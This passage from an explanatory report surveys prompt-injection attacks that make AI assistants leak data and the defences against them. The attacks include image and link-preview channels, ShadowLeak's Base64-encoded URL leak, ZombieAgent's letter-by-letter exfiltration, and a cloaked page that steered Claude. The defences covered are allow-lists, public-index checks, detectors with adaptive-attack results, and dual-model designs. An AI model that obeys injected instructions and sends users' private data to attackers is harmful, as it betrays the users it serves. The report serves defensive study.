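A team may make its own display safe but then send the answer to another program that loads links, such as a messaging app that previews them. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do* shows that Slack previews links by default in messages from both apps and people, and that the request comes from Slack's own servers. Sending the answer as plain text doesn't help, because Slack recognises bare URLs.

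A Slack app can turn off link previews with two settings in each message it sends, one for ordinary links and one for media. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent used through messaging apps, was exposed by default on Telegram in early 2026, and that one line in its configuration file turned previews off. Without previews, users lose the thumbnail and title. The link still works, so a deceived user can send the data by clicking it.

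The tools developers use can also undo the fix. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a mock identity-checking app for banks that the firm built on OpenAI's platform. A second model flagged the malicious answer, and the app didn't display it. When a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image in the answer and sent the customer's passport and financial details to the attacker. This could still have happened if the app had used plain text, a filter or a strict CSP, because the viewer belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's outside screeners closed the vulnerability report in December 2025. OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026 and said a fix was under way.

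Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, had a related weakness. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explains that the agent could message its own user without approval, and that external images in a message could leak data when the user opened it. Before relying on a display fix, a team therefore needs to list every place where someone may read the model's output, including notifications, exported documents and support tools.

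### Which products this protects

Blocking external images and links completely stops data from leaving when the displayed answer is the assistant's only route to the outside. Such an assistant answers questions about files or a fixed collection of documents, has no tools that send requests, and appears only in programs the team controls. Rehberger's demonstrations against Claude and Amazon Q came close to this case, where the user uploaded a file and the data left through the displayed answer. For a product like this, the fix can take days and doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the team keeps clickable links to cite sources, an attacker can still steal data when a user clicks one.

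Images are one of several channels through which an email agent with web access, a coding assistant or a bot in a messaging app can leak data. GitHub found that Copilot in VS Code could send out an access token through a built-in browser without asking the user. Antigravity's browser tool had an allow-list, but Willison points out that it included a public service for recording incoming requests by default. Blocking images in these products is still worth the small effort, because images can leak data without a tool or a click.

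## How can an assistant fetch web pages without leaking data in the address?

An assistant that opens web pages can leak data without displaying anything. If an injection makes the assistant add private data to an address on the attacker's site and open that address, the attacker receives the data, just as they would if the assistant displayed an image from that address.

### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak*, a September 2025 report from the security firm Radware, describes such a theft through ChatGPT's deep research. This feature spends up to half an hour reading web pages and connected accounts before it writes a report. The researchers connected it to a Gmail inbox and sent the inbox an email about a company restructuring. Among ordinary-looking tasks, the email told the assistant to find an employee's name and home address and look them up on a supposed compliance website that belonged to the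 attacker. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, deep research read the message, added the employee's details to the website's address and opened the resulting link.

The researchers needed several attempts. The model refused plain instructions to send the details out, and later versions sometimes got it to open the address but without the details. The final version told the model to convert the details to Base64 first, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and presented this as a security measure. Radware says this worked every time in repeated tests, though it appears to be the email attack that OpenAI found worked only half the time. The encoding would also hide names and streets from software that searches outgoing addresses for them.

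The display fixes described above would not have helped, because OpenAI's server made the request before there was an answer to display. Radware points out that a company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its computers can't detect the request either, because it never passes through the company's network. ChatGPT already restricted image addresses in its answers, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the addresses deep research could open. They reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

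The control therefore has to run on the server that makes the request, as a rule about which addresses it may fetch.

### Lists of permitted domains

The simplest such rule is a domain allow-list, which blocked every request in the Silent Egress experiment. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says these lists help but raises two objections to relying on them.

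Redirects can get around a list of allowed domains. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to another address, and some take the destination from the link itself. If the fetching code checks only the first domain, an attacker can write a link that starts at a listed site and ends at the attacker's server with the stolen data attached. To prevent this, the code can stop at each redirect and check the next domain against the list before requesting it. The listed site still receives the data, but the redirect no longer carries it to the attacker.

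Rechecking does not help when the listed site itself gives outsiders access to the data, as Google Forms did in the Superhuman case. Claude's code environment had this problem with a domain that Anthropic owned. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a theft through Anthropic's API, the service that developers' programs use to reach Claude. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, the attack used the API's file storage with the attacker's own access key. The post also lists a June 2026 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool's list of trusted sites included Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and data, and the fix was to remove that domain from the list.

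OpenAI's other objection is that people visit far more sites than any list can hold, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which teach people to click through without thinking. This is a serious problem for a general assistant like ChatGPT, but much less so for a support agent that needs only the company's manuals, because the team can list one or two domains and block everything else without asking anyone.

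Even a short list of allowed domains can admit unintended sites. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool Claude uses to open pages, explains that listing a domain also permits all its subdomains. If a team lists a hosting company that gives each customer a subdomain, it permits every customer's site. Developers can narrow an entry to one part of a site. Anthropic also warns about look-alike domains, such as a well-known name with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic one, and recommends listing only names in plain Latin characters.

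### OpenAI's rule: only addresses that are already public

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add an employee's details to the end of an address. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware describes how it got around this with an email that contained a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses one after another. Radware also numbered the addresses by position so that the attacker's server could put the characters in order.

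Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would then open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a general rule of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that finds web pages by following links, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
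2. When the assistant is about to fetch an address automatically, ordinary code looks for exactly that address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the assistant may open the page or load the image.
4. If it isn't, OpenAI either tells the assistant to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The crawler has to be independent of the conversations. If its records included every address that assistants had tried to open, an address containing a secret could become "known" because of an earlier leak.

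For example, suppose an injection makes the assistant add a 40-character access key to the end of an address on the attacker's site. The crawler could have recorded that address only if someone had already published it with the key in it. The attacker doesn't know the key and can't publish an address for every possible key, because with 64 possible characters in each position there are 64⁴⁰, or about 10⁷². The address therefore fails the check, and the server sends nothing unless the user approves the request despite the warning.

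The same check stops most leaks through redirects. A link that carries the stolen key inside a trusted site's redirect address is also new, so it fails the check. A known address can still redirect to the attacker's server, but the known address contains no fresh data to pass on.

The protection is weaker for short secrets. There are only a million six-digit codes, and a large website can have a million pages. An attacker who got the crawler to record one page for each code could learn any code from a single request.

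### How much can a choice of known addresses reveal?

The attacker can also use fewer pages and more requests, as in ZombieAgent. *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the technical paper OpenAI published with its post, acknowledges this weakness. Rehberger, who first described the weakness in 2023, points this out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The attacker needs 36 indexed pages to have one for each letter and digit, and a medium-sized blog probably already has that many. An attacker with a bigger site could assign meanings to thousands of pages and explain the code to the model in the injected text.

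As with GitHub's signed images, each request can carry at most log₂N bits when the attacker has N known addresses. The table shows the fewest requests that could carry each secret.

| Known addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 240 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 47 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 13 |

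A real attack would probably need more, because a model following a long code table will make mistakes. But on these figures, OpenAI's rule limits how fast data leaks and does not stop the leak. The rule works well against the theft of whole emails but does little to protect a single fact, such as whether a company is about to be sold, because the answer takes only one bit.

Embrace The Red suggests also keeping a copy of each fetched page for a few minutes, so that a second visit sends no request, and refusing to open the same address twice in one session. Either would stop an attacker from reusing the page for "e" each time that letter appears. But an attacker could prepare a separate page for each position, as Radware did, so a ten-character secret would need 360 indexed pages instead of 36. With thousands of pages, a ban on repeats hardly reduces the leak. A cap on the number of requests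 is more effective because it applies however many pages the attacker has. Five requests among 36 addresses can carry about 26 bits, enough for five characters.

OpenAI says its mechanism, Safe Url, also covers pages opened in its Atlas browser and searches in deep research. Rehberger still worries that OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may build features without it. The Codex leak that PromptArmor reported in April 2026 suggests he was right. It used an image address that contained text from the user's emails, so the crawler could not have seen that address before.

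The rule also does not make a page's content safe. OpenAI says a page that passes the check can still mislead the user or contain harmful instructions.

### Claude's rule: where the address came from

Claude opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch. Anthropic's rule is that the tool may open an address only if that exact address has already appeared in an approved part of the conversation, which can be checked without a crawler. In the Claude app, the approved addresses were those the user had typed and those Claude's search tool had returned. An address that Claude composes itself appears in neither place, so the tool refuses it even if an injection persuades Claude to request it.

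When the version for developers came out, Willison (2025) pointed out in *Claude API* that it approved any address in a "user message". Developers' programs often paste emails and documents into that message along with the user's request, so an attacker's address in that text counts as one the user supplied. Despite this weakness, Willison thought the ban on composed addresses gave the most protection against common thefts.

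In July 2026, Ayush Paul used a different gap in the app, which still let Claude open links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Paul claimed on his site that it was protected against abuse, and told Claude to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical list of profiles. The site sent this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who checked the site in a browser would not have seen the text.

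*The Read-Only Lie* estimates how much data leaked. Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice carried about 4.75 bits. Paul's name, employer and home city came to roughly 30 characters, or 143 bits. Claude had worked out the city from the name of a school event, so the attack could also reach facts the user had never stated.

Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay him a reward. It fixed the problem by no longer letting web_fetch follow links on the pages it fetches, so Claude can't work through a manual or a long list page by page unless the user or a search supplies each address. *The Read-Only Lie* suggests a compromise in which Claude may follow links only on sites that the user names in that conversation. This would keep most of Claude's ability to follow links, but it might not stop an attack like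 Paul's. His site posed as a coffee shop, and a user could easily ask Claude to look at a coffee shop's website.

The repaired rule still lets the assistant fetch any page that a search returns, so an attacker with many pages in the search results could in principle receive a few bits of data per request, much as under OpenAI's rule.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to close the hole Paul described themselves, by using the url_sources setting to exclude links found on fetched pages. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, shows that these links still counted as approved by default in November 2026.

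The same setting matters for any agent that runs code. Results from the developer's own tools also count as approved, even when they repeat text that Claude wrote. Claude could therefore write a program that prints a new address containing private data, and web_fetch would accept it, which defeats the rule completely. Anthropic describes how to exclude the tool that runs the code. A developer can list either the tools to exclude or the tools to accept. Listing the tools to accept is safer because any tool added later stays excluded.

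Three smaller limits reduce the damage a mistake could do. The tool refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, so leaking a long email would take several requests. It also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless the developer or the user supplied that key. This check has to recognise the key, so an encoded one might pass. Developers can also limit the number of fetches per turn, but there is no limit by default.

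### A web setting that left the fetch tool on

Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent, works across Atlassian products such as the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploaded a guide with a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo added the text of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site and opened it without asking for approval. It had no rule against opening addresses it composed itself.

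Atlassian lets an organisation turn off web search for all its users, but this didn't stop the attack because it removed the tool that searches the web and left the tool that opens the results. When the user later returned to the chat, it showed the suggested ticket changes and no trace of the request.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian opened a case but sent nothing further in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Rovo also displayed images from its answers, so blocking only the fetch tool would have left another way for data to leak.

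An administrator can test a setting like this without staging an attack. They turn off web access, ask the agent to open an address on a server the organisation controls, and check the server's log. If the request appears there, the setting has not removed the channel.

### Lockdown Mode

The strictest option is to stop making live requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. This also stops the letter-by-letter attacks. ChatGPT can still choose among an attacker's pages, but it reads OpenAI's copies, so the attacker's server records nothing. Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* recommends a similar design, in which a trusted third party looks at the website and passes the information to the agent.

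Stored pages may be out of date or missing, so the mode suits research on settled subjects better than questions about today's prices. Users also lose deep research, agent mode and the other features mentioned earlier. OpenAI says users with personal accounts also lose live access to outside services and some connected features, including Finances and the shopping agents. Users keep memory, file uploads and image generation.

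OpenAI introduced the mode in February 2026 for organisations such as large companies, schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, connected apps can still leak data because the mode does not turn them all off. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to write anything unless the administrator is sure no attacker could see the result. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, though the app may still supply the data an attacker wants. On personal accounts, users can turn the mode off for a single chat, so an attacker could use an injection to try to persuade them to do so.

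### What the rules cost

| Rule | Infrastructure | Pages blocked | Warnings | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain allow-list | A list, code that checks every redirect, and regular review | Every site not listed | Many, if users can override the list | Open-ended web research |
| Public-index check | A crawler and an index covering much of the web | Pages too new or too private for the crawler to have found | One for each unknown address that the assistant doesn't give up on | Few |
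| User and search addresses only | Code that records where each address came from | Pages that neither the user nor a search supplied | None; the tool returns an error | Following links from page to page |
| Stored pages only | A large store of web pages | Pages not in the store, and recent changes | None for browsing | Live information |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods differ most in the infrastructure they need. OpenAI can afford a crawler, but few teams that build on someone else's model can. Anthropic's rule needs only a record of approved addresses and an exact comparison, which a small team can write itself or get with web_fetch. For that tool, Anthropic charges only the usual price of the text that Claude reads, which is about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a long research paper.

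How often OpenAI's check blocks harmless requests is harder to estimate, because its post gives no figure. Links to private documents, personal booking pages and articles published minutes ago are likely to fail, and people often want an assistant to read such pages. Claude accepts an address that the user pastes into the chat. Embrace The Red's understanding is that ChatGPT also treats a pasted address as safe for that conversation. An unattended agent has nobody to paste the address, so it has to do without the page.

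## How much does detection stop, and what does it cost?

The controls in the last two sections limit where data can go, while a detector is meant to spot the attack itself. A team considering a detector needs to know how often it misses attacks designed to evade it and how much ordinary work it interrupts.

### What each check examines

| Kind of check | What it examines | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
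| Pattern filter | Text, for listed words, characters or formats | Any wording or encoding that nobody listed |
| Trained input classifier | Incoming text, for similarity to known attacks | Attacks that read like ordinary work messages, and text that becomes readable only later |
| LLM judge | Incoming text, against a written description of an attack | Attacks outside the description, or written to mislead the judge as well |
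| Internal-state detector | Changes in a model's internal activity as it reads outside text | Attacks that barely change that activity |
| Outgoing check | Answers and tool calls, for secrets or suspicious content | Secrets in a form it doesn't recognise |
| Model trained to resist | Everything in its input | Injections that pass for part of the user's task |

Pattern filters are cheap, and an engineer can read the rules to see exactly what they block. But someone has to think of each pattern in advance, which was the weakness of Yang's text-matching rules.

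A trained classifier can also recognise attacks that resemble its training examples without matching them exactly. Developers call Microsoft's Prompt Shields through Azure's content safety service. Microsoft notes that the application must then block the flagged text or take other defensive action. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to check whether a text contains an attack.

Microsoft's research tool TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text to see whether the text has changed the task. It can take these measurements on a separate open model, so it also works for assistants whose internals the team can't inspect.

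### Instructions that a scanner can't read

Input classification relies on the assumption that the scanned text is the text the model will later follow. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack in which this assumption failed. A web page contained strongly encrypted instructions and everything a program needed to decrypt them. When a user asked xAI's assistant Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions by running code in its own environment. Grok then followed the instructions it had received as program output and sent the user's chat history to the attacker.

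A classifier reads text but doesn't run programs, so it could not have recovered these encrypted instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that researchers blame this kind of static scanning for the failure. Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August.

A team might have caught this attack by scanning the output of every program before the model read it, or by treating any page containing instructions to decrypt something as suspicious. Adversa AI, which sells security software for AI agents, recommends restricting any tool call whose contents come from fetched or decrypted text. This rule depends on where the text came from, so it still applies when the attacker disguises the text differently.

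### Attackers who adapt

Tests on a fixed set of old attacks are a poor guide to how well a detector will stop an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

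Four of the twelve were input detectors. The researchers tested these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks and some of the text its tools return contains an injection. One language model wrote candidate injections, another scored how close each came to working, and the most promising went back for rewriting. The attacker had up to 800 attempts at each scenario and could see the detector's verdict and confidence score. These are the results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro:

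| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Median attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attacker beat it in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also kept the agent from finishing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do. PromptGuard, Meta's detector, barely reduced the agent's ability to do its tasks, but it stopped very few attacks, even when the attack was fixed. None of the four detectors gave strong protection with only a small loss of function.

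Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful injections didn't look harmful. One presented the attacker's goal as a step that a new company policy required. Companies often send real messages like this, so a detector strict enough to catch the injection would also flag many of the real ones.

The test gave the attacker more information than a stranger sending an email would normally have. However, anyone can download Protect AI's detector and test attacks on a copy, and an attacker can often open an account with the assistant the victim uses. People also did better than the automated attacker. In a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang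 and colleagues) had earlier bypassed all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50%.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest that more closely resembled the email theft described at the start. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people tried to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised email. At the hardest level, the email had to contain a profit forecast from another message in the inbox. To succeed, the attacker's message had to reach the model, get past the detector and produce a tool call with the right recipient and content. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which of these steps had worked.

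They made 461,640 submissions. In the first round, fewer than 1% achieved the whole goal. The detectors differed widely:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged | Teams that beat it at the hardest level | Average tries before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.4% | 0.0% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 4.0% | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 5.0% | 32% | 506 |

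The catch rates come from about 25,000 first-round attacks that had made the model call the email tool. The organisers measured false alarms on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, and may have used different detector settings for the two tests. The hardest-level figures are for GPT-4o mini, and the average number of tries includes only teams that succeeded.

A catch rate can be misleading. The judge caught 99.4% of these attacks, but almost a third of the teams that attempted the hardest level still beat it because they could keep trying. Prompt Shields caught fewer attacks but flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 false alarms in a million emails.

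Combining the detectors raised the catch rate to 99.8% and the false positive rate to 10%. With Spotlighting added, 17% of teams still beat the defences at the hardest level. The organisers then strengthened the defences for the second round, and nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o mini. They changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the system instructions and several other things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. The attacks also became harder to catch, and the original Prompt Shields classifier detected only 42.5% of the successful tool calls from that round.

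Attacks that evaded the detectors were also weaker. In the first round, the model called the email tool in about 19% of the attacks that the detectors flagged, but only 4% of those they missed. A blunt command is more likely to control the model but is also easier to recognise, so an attacker who softens it to get past the detector loses some of that control.

### Rewording the request and disguising the secret

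Rahman and Kim (2026) studied the effect of wording more closely in *The Framing Gap*, though on older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each agent a made-up secret, told it to protect the secret, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent could make one request, which a dummy tool recorded without sending.

GPT-4o resisted ten plainly worded types of attack in all 200 trials. When the page presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, it leaked the secret in 40% of trials, including every trial with two of the eight versions. Removing the instruction to protect the secret made little difference, which suggests the model was handling the leak as part of its task without checking it against a rule.

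The researchers then reworded one of the strongest versions in five ways, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of success. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and thirteen new pages failed in all 130 trials. An attacker therefore gains a lot from one published example that works.

The study also found that a separate judge, asked a narrow question, can catch injections that the model doing the task would follow. GPT-4o mini leaked the secret in 62.5% of the reworded trials. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a page contained instructions to reveal or transmit a secret, it flagged all 80 attacks and no clean pages. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound because their prompt described exactly the attacks they were testing.

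Checks on outgoing requests did worse. When the page asked GPT-4o to disguise the secret, a filter that looked for the exact secret reduced the leak rate only from 56.7% to 50%. A better filter, which decoded the disguises its designers expected, stopped every leak that used them but none that used a simple letter-substitution cipher they had left out. Splitting the secret across requests, as in the Silent Egress experiment, could also defeat such a filter. A strict allow-list of destinations stops both methods.

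### Models trained to resist

Training can teach a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This adds no separate checking step, but a model can learn to resist the attacks used in training without learning the general rule. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, 5% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way. GPT-5 mini, with no added defence, resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

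Newer models are considerably better at resisting injections. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on techniques from their contest. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% of the time against GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.4 could not revise the ones that failed.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models, show how often prompt injections succeed after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the two later models.

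| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
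| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so only rows from the same test can be compared fairly. An agent's environment matters as much as its model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface. The added safeguards reduced those failures, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

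Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are typical of real browsing, probably fewer than 2.3% of real scenarios are vulnerable. This is a large improvement, and it makes the choice of model an important part of a team's defence. New kinds of attack may fall outside the test, so the result isn't a guarantee. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1.

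### What a small miss rate means over many attempts

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting past the detector at least once, because the chance that it catches all 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If attempts were fully independent, the 4.7% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios resist however often the attacker tries, while others fail quickly. Assuming independence therefore overstates the average risk from repeated attempts, but a team whose product is one of the weak scenarios faces a higher risk than the average.

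An attacker can also send the same attack to many people without knowing in advance whose assistants it will work on. If an email works on 0.1% of the assistants that read it, sending it to 10,000 people leads to about ten thefts.

### The cost of false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary messages, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000,000 items a day and ten are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of attacks will flag nearly all ten. If it also flags 0.5% of harmless items, it will raise about 5,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 500 will be real.

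If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the company needs 167 hours of review a day, or about 21 full-time staff. If it blocks flagged items automatically instead, users lose 5,000 harmless messages or pages a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%, or one harmless item in 100,000. The LLM judge in the email contest flagged 5% of harmless items, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

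The same detector is far more useful where attacks are common. If 1,000 of the million items were malicious, about one alarm in six would be real. A team can raise the share of malicious items among those it checks by checking only the riskiest, such as emails from unknown senders that the assistant reads just before it tries to contact an outside server.

Two detectors in sequence can also help. In the example, the team could send the roughly 5,000 flagged items to an LLM judge and raise an alarm only for those the judge also flags. If the judge has a 5% false positive rate and the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, about 250 false alarms would remain. The judge would read only 0.5% of the traffic, but it would never examine an attack the first detector misses. Letting either detector raise the alarm catches more attacks but combines their false alarms, as the 10% rate for the combined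 defences in the contest shows.

### Running costs and delay

Pattern filters and small classifiers are cheap to run compared with large models. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that LLM judges cost much more than text classifiers, but they give no prices. If each of the million items is as long as an average web page, about 2,500 tokens, a judge processes 2.5 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs roughly $2,500 a day. Reviewing the 5,000 false alarms at an assumed $50 an hour costs about $8,350, so the review can cost more than the detector.

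MELON, another defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, roughly doubles the computing needed because it runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. With MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it, and adaptive attacks still succeeded in 89% of scenarios.

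The delay that detection adds depends on when the check runs. If a classifier has to approve text before the model reads it, the user waits for the classifier and then for the model. A team can run them at the same time and hold back the answer and any tool calls until the classifier finishes. This avoids most of the delay, but the team pays for model output that it may throw away. A check on the answer has to wait until there is enough text to judge, which slows streaming.

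Before users notice any change, a team can run the detector on a few days of real traffic without letting it block anything, and record the delay, the bill and the number of harmless items flagged.

### What detection adds

An input detector can stop an attack even if nobody knew about its exfiltration channel. Before Check Point's report, a team would probably not have thought to block domain-name lookups from ChatGPT's code environment, but a detector could still have stopped an attack that used them by flagging the malicious instructions. A detector can also catch attacks that involve no theft, such as the invoice email with false payment details.

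Detectors also alert a security team to attacks. Prompt Shields alerts appear in Microsoft's Defender portal, and Microsoft says security staff can connect them with other incidents there to work out the full extent of an attack. If the attack came by email, staff can then remove copies from other inboxes before more assistants read them.

A fast response to alerts greatly reduces the advantage of repeated attempts. The attacker who makes 100 attempts against a detector with a 1% miss rate will trigger 99 alerts on average. If the team blocks the attacker after the first alert, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 1%, because the attack then succeeds only if the detector misses the first attempt. But nobody can respond that quickly if the alert is one of 5,000 that day, so a low false positive rate may be more useful than a slightly higher catch rate.

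The attacker can avoid some of these alerts by using new sender addresses or by testing the injection on a private account until it works. An email tested this way may get past the detector the first time the victim's assistant reads it, as the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in 2025.

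## What do separated models and data-flow rules guarantee, and at what price?

Model separation and information-flow control are meant to keep private data safe even when a detector misses the attack and the model obeys it.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find Bob's address in my notes and send him the report." Other people can edit the notes, and an attacker has added hidden instructions. An ordinary agent reads the notes with all its tools available, so the attacker could make it send the report to a different address, or search the user's mailbox for passwords and send those too.

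### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model has the tools and reads only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores every result under a placeholder name, so the privileged model can refer to a piece of text without seeing it. The request would run like this:

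1. The privileged model asks for the notes, and the controller stores them as $NOTES.
2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address. The controller gives $NOTES to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model asks for the report, and the controller stores it as $REPORT.
4. The privileged model orders an email to $ADDRESS with $REPORT attached. The controller fills in the real values and sends it.

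The attacker can't add a mailbox search to this list, because the model that writes it never reads the notes. But the quarantined model does read them, and the hidden instructions can make it return the attacker's address as Bob's. The controller then sends the report to the attacker. Separation therefore protects the choice of tool calls but not the values that go into them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw.

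Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes for a worse user experience. Later adding even one feature that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. He made one exception, allowing the privileged model to see answers that ordinary code can check against a fixed set of categories.

### Six patterns that give up some tasks

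In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) present six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern rules out some tasks.

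| Pattern | How it would handle the request | What the attacker's note could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "email a report to a saved contact", and sees no results | Nothing, because no model reads the notes |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads the notes | Change the address and the text of the email |
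| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each note and returns a restricted answer | Corrupt the answer from that one note |
| Dual model | The privileged model handles the address as a placeholder | Change the address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined model | Change the address, unless another rule checks it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | Change the address; this pattern targets malicious text in the user's own prompt |

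How much protection comes from restricting the quarantined model's answers depends on the restriction. If the model may return any valid email address, it can return the attacker's. If it must choose one of the user's saved contacts, the attacker can at most have the report sent to the wrong contact, but the assistant can no longer write to Bob unless he is a saved contact.

### CaMeL: labels on every value

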